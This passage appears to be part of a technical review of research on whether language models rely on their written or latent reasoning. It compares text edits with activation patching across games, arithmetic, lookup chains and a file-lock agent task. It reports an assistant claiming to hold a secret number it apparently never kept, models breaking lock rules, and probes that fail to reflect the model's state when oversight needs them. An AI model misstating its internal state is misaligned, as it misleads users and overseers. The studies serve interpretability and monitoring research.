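| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 82% | 56% |

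In Hangman, giving the models somewhere to write the word almost solved the problem. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth as long as the kept reasoning. With GPT-OSS 120B, the pattern was the same whether the branches split after two, six or eight turns.

The models failed in different ways. Without a memory, GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, while the 120B version often confirmed several words in the same game. Qwen3 32B tended to reveal its diagnosis, which may be why a memory hardly helped it.

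Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation. In Hangman, these scored between 0% and 14%, no better than the conversation alone. In the diagnosis task, one of them raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to 50%, although the paper reports that the systems did no better than the conversation alone. It isn't obvious why storing public messages would help a model keep a secret, unless it made the model more likely to arrive at the same illness in every branch.

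### Testing the impossibility proof

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent can't host such a game properly if its replies depend only on the public conversation. They set two requirements:

- Consistency: there is some fixed word for which every reply is the one that the rules demand.
- Openness: until the rules leave only one possible word, at least one other word also fits the conversation.

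To prove this, suppose the player has guessed D, A and T, and the board shows "_ _ a _ _ t". Both "planet" and "quaint" fit. The player now guesses E. If the secret is "planet", the agent must fill in the fifth letter, and if it is "quaint", the agent must report a miss. But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the agent gives the same reply and can't be right in both. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probability of each reply would still be the same for both words.

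An agent could always play "planet" after this opening message and check every guess against it. Its replies would depend only on the conversation, which includes the opening, and would always fit one fixed word. "Quaint" would also still fit the board. The agent therefore seems to satisfy both requirements, which is impossible under the theorem.

The proof fails because it depends on what the agent would reply if the secret were "quaint", and this agent's secret is never "quaint". Consistency, as defined, requires the replies to fit some fixed word, but the proof shows only that they can't fit every word the agent might have chosen. According to an appendix to the same paper, greedy decoding with a fixed prompt would always give the same secret. The tested models came close to this. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, was especially likely to reveal "planet". A model without a memory could pass some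 games by arriving at its most likely word separately in each branch, and this may account for some of the 12% in the table.

The argument does establish, more narrowly, that if an agent could have picked either of two words after the same conversation, and nothing records its pick, its later replies can't depend on that pick. To use a random choice later, the model needs a record of it somewhere, but it doesn't need one for a choice it can work out again from the text.

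The same is true of hidden states, which contain nothing about a random choice unless it affected a token that the model can still reread. When chat software deletes the reasoning and the model rereads the remaining text, the effect is similar to a restart in *MEMENTO*. The hidden states at Gemini's six blanks may have encoded "GALAXY" when the model first wrote them, because the reasoning was still in the context. If those states are recomputed without the reasoning, they could encode only that the word has six letters. Keeping the original cache might preserve the word, as it partly preserved the passcode, but the model might not be able to use information that a probe can read.

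### Consistent answers without a secret

Consistent answers in a number game are weak evidence that a model has picked a number. In bulls-and-cows, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores each guess by how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) describe five games they played against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. They checked every answer against all 27,216 possible numbers. The assistant said in each game that it had picked a number, but in all five its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. When the player guessed that number, the assistant replied that only two digits were in the right place.

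Five games on one account are a small sample, but Kocakir and Ugurdag also describe a hypothetical host that never settles on a number. For each guess, this host draws a number at random from those that still fit its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number and then discards it. The host never contradicts itself, and its games follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest host that picks a number at random at the start and keeps it, so the player can't tell the two apart from their answers.

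The branching test used by Baldelli and colleagues would usually detect such a host. If 500 numbers still fit, the host would name one of them in the first branch, but when asked about that number in another branch, it would confirm it only about once in 500 times. The agent that always plays "planet" would pass. The test therefore checks whether the conversation and any memory determine the secret, not whether the model stored it anywhere.

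Whether a model can keep a secret also depends on the software around it. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that OpenAI now lets developers carry reasoning over between turns and that newer Claude models keep it by default. When the reasoning is kept, the secret is in the text again, though not in the part the user reads.

### Models that reason in vectors

Latent reasoning models pass a vector from one step to the next. Coconut feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input, without first converting it into a token as an ordinary model would. CODI trains one model to work in two modes, either writing out its reasoning or producing a fixed number of vectors. Training pushes the vector mode's hidden state just before the answer to match the written mode's. Because the vectors contain no words to edit, researchers replace or erase the vectors themselves.

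In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of arithmetic. Each arithmetic step multiplies the running value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16. The model has six latent steps between a start marker and the answer.

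A probe could read the intermediate value, 13, with high confidence at all six latent steps. Liang and Pan then changed the second input, which changes the intermediate value, and patched in states from the original run one at a time. A patch at the start marker, after the second layer, restored the original answer every time. Patches at the first latent step restored it about 80% of the time, and patches in the earlier layers at the second step restored it about 70% of the time. Patches at the later steps never restored it, although the probe could read the value just as well there.

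Another of Liang and Pan's experiments complicates their inference that the important computation happens early. They blocked the answer position from attending to the start marker, the end marker and all the latent steps except one. Any one of the first four steps was enough to recover most of the accuracy, including the third and fourth, where patches had failed. The start marker alone was not enough, although a patch there had worked perfectly.

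The two results are compatible if the steps hold copies of the same value. A patch at the start marker changes every later step, because the model computes those steps from the marker. Patching only the fourth step leaves the wrong value at the first three, where it can still affect the answer position. The failed patches therefore don't show that the model doesn't use the later steps.

When Liang and Pan changed the last input, patching the latent steps never restored the answer, but patching the answer position after the second layer always did. The model seems to compute the intermediate value in the latent steps and combine it with the last input only when it answers.

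Longer chains did not produce longer latent reasoning. With three calculations, both intermediate values appeared in the latent steps, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two did. Liang and Pan also varied the number of latent steps from 1 to 20 for chains of 31 calculations and found no qualitative difference.

They attribute this to the task, which doesn't require the model to remember all the earlier inputs. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by one of these erases some information about the earlier inputs. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs. With a prime divisor such as 41, no multiplication erases anything, so the answer depends on every input. Accuracy fell sharply in that case, and the last intermediate value could no longer be read from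 the latent steps. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could directly control how much each step erased. These are tiny models built for artificial tasks, but they show that a model with room for step-by-step reasoning may use it for a shorter computation.

### Erasing one latent step

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests larger models on more familiar questions. It applies Coconut and CODI to three base models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-4B, each with six latent steps. It sets one step's vector to zero, lets the model compute the remaining steps as usual, and records how often the answer changes.

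On GSM8K, erasing a step changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several of the models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Steps in the middle often mattered more than others. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models, and stronger base models were less sensitive than weaker ones.

Some of these answers may have changed only because the zeros disrupted the model, since a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model produces by itself and the measure counts any new answer. The low rates are just as ambiguous. Several steps may hold copies of the same value, as in Liang and Pan's model, so removing one copy might not change the answer even if the model uses that value.

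The researchers also stopped the model after each step and made it answer. On CommonsenseQA, the model solved most of the questions it ever got right within the first few steps, while on GSM8K the total often kept rising up to the sixth step. The total includes every question the model has answered correctly at any stop so far, even if it would get the question wrong at a later one. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can therefore raise the total.

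The researchers traced how the steps affect one another by changing one step, reading out the model's prediction of the correct answer at each later step, and measuring how much it shifted. In models that reason in words, each step mostly affected the next one. In the latent models, the influence often skipped steps, sometimes going from an early step straight to the last. The comparison is uneven because a latent step is a single vector, while a written step spans many tokens and the researchers represented it by the hidden state at its last token.

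Finally, they looked at yes-or-no questions on which the same model sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no". At each latent step, they measured the support for both answers in two ways. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" in its usual answer format strongly favoured one side from the first steps. When the researchers read the step's vector in a separate, hand-written context, both answers kept substantial support until the last step. An experimenter using only the first measure would conclude that the model settled on its answer early, while one using only the second would conclude that it decided at the end.

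## Testing the same decisions with text edits and with patching

Most of the studies so far used either text edits or patches, and they used different models and problems, so when their results disagree, the cause could be the method, the model or the task. Three studies from September and October 2026 each applied both methods to a single task, and one of them altered the same reasoning steps with both.

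Researchers who edit text often work out in advance which answer an edit should produce. *Breaking the Chain* uses tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from an intermediate structure. For example, a grade may be the sum of the scores in a rubric, so changing one score leads to only one correct grade. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), replacing intermediate results in the written reasoning changed the final result as expected in many cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also work out in advance which answer a patch should produce.

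### One step, altered twice

They generated 250 lookup problems like the Zorb example, 50 for each length from two to six steps, and told the model to write out every step before it answered. For each step, they also wrote a variant of the prompt that changed one fact so that the step gave a different name. A program checked the expected answers to all 1,000 variants.

The researchers kept only the runs in which the model answered correctly in the exact format, which left 224 runs for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. They then tested two ways of changing the name in each step: editing the text and deleting everything after the edit, or patching the hidden states at that name at one layer. The model continued from each change, and they counted the change as a success only if the model gave the predicted answer.

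Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text edits and patches on the same 851 steps from Qwen3-4B. Text edits succeeded on 88.2% of the steps, and patches at layer 8, the layer they use for their main results, succeeded on 76.9%. They report that only the text edit succeeded on 111 steps and only the patch on 14. Given the percentages, both succeeded on 640 steps and neither on 86.

| | Patch gives the target | Patch does not |
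|---|---|---|
| Text edit gives the target | about 640 | 111 |
| Text edit does not | 14 | about 86 |

The text edit flipped about 98% of the answers that the patch flipped, missing 14, and it flipped another 111 that the patch did not. The net difference is 97 steps, or 11.4 percentage points. The reported significance test treats the steps as independent, although each run contributes several, but a split of 111 to 14 leaves little doubt that the text edit flips more answers.

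The controls described earlier suggest that the patches worked through the content of the step. At most 19% of patches at the step changed the answer to something other than the target. The success rate was slightly higher at layer 4 (78.3%). In the smaller model, the effect disappeared by layers 12 to 16 of 28.

### Whether the text edit overstates reliance

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps, and they recommend treating the scores as upper bounds. They worry that the model may simply reread a transcript that the edit has made inconsistent.

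But a transformer can reread a word only by attending to the hidden states computed at that word. In the text edit, the experimenters replaced one name and deleted everything after it, so the only differences from the original run were the hidden states at that name and what the model then computed from them. In all 111 cases where only the text edit worked, changing the hidden states at the step was enough to produce the target. The patch changed some of those states, but too few.

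One reason a patch might succeed less often than a text edit is that a patch at one layer leaves the keys and values of the lower layers unchanged, whereas a text edit acts as a patch at the input and changes them all. On this view, success falls from 88.2% at the input to 78.3% at layer 4, 76.9% at layer 8 and zero at layer 20 because later patches leave more keys and values unchanged.

The second reason is that the names, which have up to three tokens each, can differ in length. If the new name is shorter, the patch covers only the end of the old one. The first token of "Mek" might then keep its original state, so later tokens would have access to a mixture of two names. The text edit always replaces the whole name. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane mention this limitation of patching but don't report the results for names of equal length.

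Work on how models recall facts from their weights also suggests that patching one layer may not be enough. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name such as "Angela Merkel" before the model can give her mother tongue. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one other set that worked. This evidence is indirect because the lookup problems put their facts in the prompt, but a model with several routes to the same information can easily give the same answer after one of them is changed.

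The failed carry patches in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* were also narrow, covering the eight tokens before the relevant column at layer 27 of Olmo-3-7B. None of the 64 patches produced the predicted sum, although probes could read the carry. A method that learned which part of the hidden state to swap produced the predicted sum in 12.5% of cases in the fully trained model. The paper lists a poor choice of location among the possible explanations.

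The control in which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the underlying fact in the prompt also suggests that patching falls short. They describe its 83% success rate as an upper bound on achievable flips, but their text edits reached 88.2%, so 83% can't be a limit on how often the model uses a step. Even when a patch targets the original fact, it fails in about one case in six, though some of those failures may come from errors the model makes when it writes new reasoning.

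The paper also reports that patches at the step reached about 96% of this ceiling, but its own figures give 93% for layer 8 (76.9 divided by 83) and 94% for layer 4, a difference that rounding doesn't explain. The error is small, and patching the steps still worked nearly as well as patching the facts themselves. Because the ceiling is the most that patching can achieve, 76.9% looks like a low estimate of reliance.

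A fairer comparison would use names of equal length and patch every layer at the step. If the success rate then rose to 88% or more, the narrow patch would explain the gap. If it stayed near 77%, the gap would have to come from something else about the text edit. A text-edit score is also not an upper bound in general, since Kang and colleagues found that middle-layer patches succeeded more often than text edits in arithmetic.

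### What happens in longer chains

For Qwen3-4B, the patch succeeded in 75% to 79% of cases at every problem length. The text edit succeeded more often, by 20.2 points on two-step problems and 6.6 points on six-step problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that text edits overstate reliance most on easy problems, where fluent reasoning inspires the most confidence. But if the patch rate is flat, the gap must narrow because text edits succeed less often on longer problems, falling from at least 95% to around 84%.

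The length of a problem also affects what the tests measure. The 1,000 variants cover every step, including the last, which states the answer. In a two-step problem, half of the interventions therefore change the answer itself, which the model only has to copy, compared with one in six in a six-step problem. Results by step position would be useful, but the paper reports them only by problem length.

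A fixed shortfall in the patch doesn't fully explain this pattern, because the patch rate should then have fallen along with the text-edit rate. Perhaps the model repairs text edits more often in longer chains. When it computes the states at the edited name "Sava", the original fact about Mek is still in the context, so those states may encode the contradiction, whereas the patched states come from a run in which the prompt and the step agreed.

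The smaller model did worse on both tests. Text edits succeeded in 67.6% of cases and patches at the best middle layer in 54.8%. The gap is 12.8 points, but the paper reports 9.9, possibly because it compared only matching steps. The success rate for patches fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems. The rate for text edits stayed 9 to 19 points higher, so it must also have fallen, from at least 77% to at most 49%.

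According to Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, the small model's reasoning becomes mere narration as problems get longer. Mistakes in later lookups are a simpler possible explanation for part of the drop in the patch success rate. After an altered step, the model still has to complete the remaining lookups, and it misses the target if it gets any of them wrong. Its 120 usable runs out of 250 are roughly what one would expect if it got each lookup right a little over 80% of the time. At that rate, later mistakes alone would lower the success rate by about 30% between two-step and six-step problems, even if the model always used the altered step. The patch success rate fell by 57%, so these mistakes could account for about half of the drop.

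The choice of measure also helps explain an apparent conflict with Jia and Mu, who found that altered steps led to wrong answers more often on harder tasks. A weak model might accept "Sava", make a mistake in the next lookup and answer with a third name. Jia and Mu would count this as a propagated error, but Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane would count it as a failure to reach the target.

### An agent that tracks file locks

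Unlike the lookup problems, the task in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) changes while the model works on it. The model controls a small file system with three log files and a report. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. The opening message lists the locked files. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The model can always work this out from the history.

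Mouseli and Moayedi ran this task with reasoning switched on or off and varied how much of the earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. The table shows what share of attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locked files.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasons each turn; only commands stay | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasons each turn; visible replies stay | 2.3% | 3.7% |
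| Reasons each turn; everything stays | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Almost all the benefit came from reasoning written just before the command. Keeping earlier reasoning made little difference in these eight-turn episodes, though in sixteen-turn episodes it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Earlier notes can also become outdated. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the experimenters then announced a switch that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the file in 36 cases when there was no announcement and in 31 when there was one. With fresh reasoning, those numbers were 52 and 21.

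To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, the researchers took 400 saved situations and put different text before the command. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts with no reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. The rate was 47% with dots of the same length and 82% with reasoning from a different episode, though the model made only 28 attempts in that last condition. With a correct table of every lock, the rate was still 32%, and the number of violations rose from 21 to 32 because the model attempted more than twice as many moves. Supplying the state of the locks was evidently not enough for the model to act on it correctly.

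### Exchanging whole passages of reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. Qwen3-8B wrote its reasoning separately for each version. The experimenters combined both histories with both passages of reasoning and had the model generate only the command. These are the results for 114 pairs in which nothing later in the history mentioned the file's lock:

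| History | Reasoning written for | Pairs in which the model moved the file | Mean log-probability of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked | 0 | −29.3 |
| Locked | Unlocked | 43 | −13.6 |
| Unlocked | Locked | at most 2 | −21.8 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | 45 | −12.1 |

Exchanging the reasoning changed the decision in about 40% of pairs, while changing the history but keeping the reasoning fixed changed it in at most two pairs. In Pearl's terms, the written reasoning mediated nearly all the effect on the decision. The model moved a locked file 43 times because the supplied reasoning treated it as unlocked, even though the model's own prompt marked it as locked.

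This experiment also puts an upper limit on how much the hidden states could have contributed beyond the words. As in the hint experiments, the second comparison includes both the direct influence of the history and any influence that the hidden states at the reasoning tokens carry beyond the words. Unless these two influences cancelled out, neither changed many decisions. They did affect the probabilities. With the reasoning for the locked version, changing the history from locked to unlocked raised the log-probability of moving the file by 7.5, but the move was still very unlikely.

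In the remaining 60% or so of pairs, the model didn't move the file with either passage, so the experiment can reveal little about them. The selection of pairs also excluded situations where the original agent later acted on the file.

The result held for Qwen3-8B when the lock had switched once since the opening message, so that the model had to work out the current state. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 of 122 pairs when the file was now locked and in 37 when it was now unlocked. With the reasoning passages exchanged, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved either kind of file after reasoning about a switched lock, so exchanging its reasoning changed little.

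### Changing only the stated fact

Exchanging a whole passage changes the stated lock status, the plan and the conclusion together. In a narrower edit, Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about whether the file was locked, for example from "alpha.log is locked" to "alpha.log is unlocked". As a control, they changed "locked" to "LOCKED", which alters the tokens but not the meaning.

In each model, the narrow edit changed whether the model moved the file in at most one pair. But in Qwen3-8B's reasoning for the locked version, it raised the log-probability of moving the file by 4.2, or 28% of the effect of exchanging the whole passage. It also weakened the model's answer when the experimenters asked whether the file was locked. The control had almost no effect.

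One of the edited passages suggests why so few decisions changed. It now described alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)" but still concluded that the report was the only unlocked file. The edit had changed the premise but left in place the plan that followed from the original premise, and the model acted on that plan.

The model may still have relied on the lock statements to form the plan when it wrote its reasoning. Here the later text stayed in place and the model generated only the command. In the lookup experiment, the experimenters deleted everything after the altered step, so the model had to write new steps from it. Cutting the reasoning just after an altered lock statement and letting the model continue would test whether the plan depends on that statement.

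### Where the lock information travels without reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi switched reasoning off for their patching experiments. They gave the model the same history followed by either a question about whether a file was locked or a prompt for the next command. They then copied hidden states from the locked version of the history into the unlocked version and measured the recovered fraction, which is 1 if the patch has as much effect as changing the history itself.

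The state answer and the command depended on different positions. In pairs where the lock never changed, patching the history except for the word that stated the lock recovered up to 0.57 of the effect on Qwen3-8B's command, at layer 20. The same patch recovered at most 0.19 of the effect on the state answer in the middle layers. Patching the tokens of the question itself recovered up to 0.72 of the effect on the state answer.

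The experimenters repeated this on 53 pairs in which the lock had switched and both outputs wrongly followed the opening value. These are the recovered fractions at layer 20:

| Patched tokens | State answer | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Question or command prompt | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Announcement of the switch | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Rest of the history | −0.01 | 0.81 |

A high recovered fraction in this table means the output depends on information about the lock, even though the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. Patching can therefore detect reliance on an outdated fact.

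The positions may differ partly because the lock becomes relevant at different points in the two prompts. The question mentions the file and its lock, so the model can gather that information there before it answers, while the command prompt doesn't name a file. The different positions therefore don't necessarily mean that the model has two separate records of the lock. Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that the two outputs follow different text and that they measured them differently.

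Their test of individual directions is stronger evidence against using the state answer to explain the action. Directions that reproduced most of the patch's effect on the state answer recovered at most 0.02 of its effect on the command. A probe trained at the last token of the question predicted the lock's state with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, but patching along its direction recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the state answer.

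The state answers were also unreliable when a switch had made the last stated value outdated, which is when a monitor would need them most. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.28 in these cases, compared with 0.99 when the last stated value was still correct. Its own reasoning raised the 0.28 to 0.77.

The patches apply only to runs without reasoning, so they can't confirm or contradict the results of exchanging the reasoning. That would require patching at the reasoning tokens of the same pairs.

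### Using a prompt edit to choose what to patch

A researcher who doesn't know where to patch can use a text edit to narrow down the options. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* does this for moral judgements about real anecdotes. In the edited prompt, the user adds one sentence suggesting that the anecdote's writer is in the wrong. This lowered agreement with the community's verdicts from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In a keyword search of 500 responses per model, which can miss some mentions, the researchers found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that mentioned the suggestion.

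The changed verdicts show that the suggestion affects the answer, but not how. To find out, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities on the same finished response with and without the suggestion in the prompt.

They then trained a small network to add a vector to the hidden state at each token, halfway through the model. Its goal was to make the probabilities under one prompt match those under the other. They measured its success as

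recovery = 1 − (remaining KL divergence / original KL divergence)

where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no improvement. For DeepSeek, the network achieved 47.8%. A network trained to reproduce the other run's hidden states came closer to those states but recovered only 20.4% of the difference in output. For Gemma, this second approach could even make the output match worse than no edit at all. So a good imitation of the hidden states may miss the parts that affect what the model writes.

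The researchers then estimated how much each added vector contributed and checked the estimates by removing vectors one at a time. For samples of ten vectors per response, the median rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Using only the vector's size as the estimate gave 0.36 for Gemma and 0.53 for DeepSeek. The estimates were less accurate when the researchers checked every token, most of which had little effect.

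The most influential vectors were often at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, or at the question that follows the suggestion in the prompt. This result only suggested a hypothesis about the model, because the trained network could have imitated the suggestion's effect in a way the model doesn't normally use, as steering can. The researchers therefore removed the network and patched in the model's own hidden states from the run with the other prompt.

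Patching the spaces and line breaks recovered 11.4% of the difference for Gemma, and patching the question recovered 11.3% for DeepSeek. Patching both groups recovered 16.2% for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. These patches also recovered more than random patches did, so the analysis had found places that the models use. In one anecdote, the patch that removed the suggestion's influence made Gemma more likely to describe the author as feeling "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious".

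The researchers call this a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80% of the difference remained. Some of it may come through other words in the response, and some may come directly from the suggestion, which appears in only one of the prompts and so has no matching position to patch. The figures also describe probabilities for a fixed response, so they don't show how changing one word could change later ones. To find out how many verdicts depend on these tokens, the researchers would need to let the model write a new response after each patch and count how often its verdict changes. If they patched in states from a prompt with a different suggestion, such as that the author is in the right, they could check whether the verdict changes to match it.

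## When the test changes the computation it measures

In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup problems, text edits produced the predicted answer more often than patches did. Kang and colleagues found the reverse in a model adding numbers. They argue that an edited step makes the model compute its answer differently, so the test changes the reliance it is supposed to measure.

### Editing one number in a sum

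The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and the task was to add two three-digit numbers step by step. The model's wording varied between runs, so the researchers rewrote its reasoning in one fixed format and filled in 256 different pairs of numbers. For 111 + 435, the format first splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, then adds them one at a time:

- 111 + 400 = 511
- 511 + 30 = 541
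- 541 + 5 = 546

It then states the total twice, once as a conclusion and once in a reminder of what to output.

Kang and colleagues changed one number, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30", and had the model write only the next number. If the model uses the written number, it should now write 641. Averaged over five steps, it wrote the predicted number 39.3% of the time. One step only requires copying the total from the end of the last addition, and even there the model used the edited number only about half the time. They infer that in the other half, the model had already determined its answer independently of the reasoning.

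But the format writes most numbers more than once, and these edits changed only one copy. The appendix reports what happened at the second addition when the researchers changed other parts of the text as well:

| Text changed | Model writes 641 |
|---|---|
| First "511" only | 9.4% |
| Second "511" only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |
| Second "511" and the "111 + 400" just before it | 52.7% |
| Second "511" and both earlier instances of "111 + 400" | 58.8% |

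When the two copies agreed, the model always followed them, even though the question still contained the original numbers and "111 + 400 = 611" is false. Similarly, changing only the last statement of the total never changed the final answer, but changing both statements changed it in 99.2% of cases.

Kang and colleagues think that when the copies disagree, the model mostly works out the intermediate sum from the original question, which would make the step a justification. They add up the success rates of separate edits and attribute the remainder to the question, which assumes that each answer has a single source. If the model combines several sources, the rates needn't add up, and the question may matter only as a tiebreaker. The 100% result supports this explanation and makes the low rate for a single edit poor evidence that the model doesn't rely on its written numbers.

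In many runs, the original number and the predicted one both had substantial probability, which also suggests a mixture. Recording only the top choice therefore makes the step look more all-or-nothing than it is.

### What the model writes after an error

In another experiment, the researchers let the model continue freely after the edit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072 continuations, and two people labelled 60 of them, which came from only five addition problems.

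| Continuation | Example | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: the model acknowledges the error and fixes it | It questions "112 + 100 = 812" and writes 212 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: the error reaches the final answer | 252 + 175 comes out as 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: an extra step cancels the error | After a wrong 500, it subtracts 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: the working leads to a wrong total, but the model states the right one | The working gives 601, and the model writes 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

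Kang and colleagues count recovery and override as justification, because the model seems to steer towards a total it already has. The extra step in the recovery example supports this reading, since the model could hardly produce 325 without some information about the right total. Override is less clear, because in their example the model immediately writes that it should recalculate. Correction is also ambiguous, because the model may redo the local sum or may detect that the working no longer leads to a total it has computed internally.

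Like Jia and Mu's labels, these four describe the response to an error, not how the model uses a step that nobody has changed.

### Patching the same step at different layers

The researchers then replaced the hidden state at the second "511" with a state from a run on 111 + 535, where 611 is the correct intermediate sum. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the predicted number, while patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the original number unchanged.

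Patching probably fails in late layers because later tokens have already attended to the number. It also fails in very early layers, where a patch is almost a text edit, so the remaining layers process "611" with a contradictory "511" just before it. A patch at layer 5 or above instead inserts a state that the model computed in a context where 611 was correct. Kang and colleagues infer that the early layers compare the number with its context and flag it as suspect, and that a middle-layer patch comes after this check, so the number isn't flagged.

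They also replaced every layer up to a chosen one, and the pattern was very similar. If later tokens detected the problem by reading the early layers at "611", patching those layers too should have changed the pattern. The result suggests instead that the important difference develops in the edited token's own residual stream.

Patching the middle layers may have worked for another reason. The two problems differ only in the hundreds digit, so the next sum in the donor run is also 641. The model writes the 30 earlier, when it splits up the second number, so the state at "611" could already contain the result of the next addition. A patch that carried over this result would produce the same answer as one that carried over only 611. The experimenters didn't run a control to separate the two, but they could have taken the state at "611" from a run on 111 + 575, where the next sum is 681. The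 patched model should then write 641 if it uses the number 611 and 681 if it uses the donor's result.

### Freezing the attention pattern

The last main experiment tested whether the edit changes where the model gets its information. The researchers saved the attention weights, together called the attention pattern, from 20 separate addition problems, with and without an edit. They then imposed these weights on the 256 edited problems. The numbers in the text could no longer affect the weights, but they could still affect the values that attention moved.

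| Attention during the edited run | Model follows the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Frozen, from edited runs | 14.7% |

Using attention weights from another problem could itself disrupt the model, but both frozen conditions involve that disruption. The gap between 73.3% and 14.7% is therefore good evidence that the edit changes the attention weights and that this change makes the model follow the edited number less often.

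Kang and colleagues describe this as the model recognising the intervention and routing around it. This description fits the written corrections. It also fits a result in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, where patching could flip the same model's verdict on whether a solution was valid, although in that case the model had been asked for a verdict. But attention weights always depend on how well queries match keys, so a head that normally links two copies of the same number will behave differently when the copies differ, even without a separate judgement that something is wrong.

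An attempt to find such a judgement was inconclusive. The researchers took a direction known to make reasoning models backtrack more, treated it as a measure of doubt, and subtracted it from the edited state at layer 12. The model then followed the edited number 56.6% of the time, while random vectors had no meaningful effect. But edited states did not, on average, lie further along this direction than unedited ones, so there is no sign that the edit had raised doubt in the first place.

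The 73.3% shouldn't be read as the model's normal level of reliance either. At the step that copies the total, the model followed the edit less often with either kind of frozen attention than it did with free attention. At the first addition, when attention was frozen to patterns from edited runs, the model often produced numbers that were neither the original nor the prediction. Kang and colleagues suspect that mismatched attention patterns damage some of the model's mechanisms. The main result also comes from one step under one prompt. With other prompts, and in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, most steps gave either the predicted number almost every time or the original almost every time.

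### Why the two studies disagree

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane worried that text edits overstate reliance because the edits are visible in the context. The addition experiments suggest that this visibility can also reduce an edit's effect. Three differences between the tasks could explain why the ranking of the two tests reversed.

The most important difference between the tasks is probably what the edit contradicts. In the addition task, the edited "611" comes directly after "511", and the two numbers should match. In the lookup task, replacing "Mek" with "Sava" contradicts only a fact in the prompt, listed among others, and the model would have to repeat the lookup to find the conflict. The table of copies provides a partial test of this explanation. Once both copies read 611, the text edit worked every time, so no patch could have worked better.

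Another difference is how easily the model can do without the step. Given no special instructions, GPT-OSS-20B answered simple sums without meaningful working, so it could get the right number another way. A small model following a chain of invented names may have no other way, though Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane didn't report how often their models could answer directly. The 100% result shows that a model with an alternative doesn't always use it. The alternative seems to matter mainly when the written numbers disagree. Neither study varied the model's ability to answer directly while keeping the kind of edit the same.

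The patches also differed in how much they replaced. A three-digit number is a single token in GPT-OSS-20B, so the patch covered the whole number, and including the lower layers made little difference. In the lookup task, the patch left the lower layers unchanged and could miss part of a name. No one has measured how much these omissions weakened the patch.

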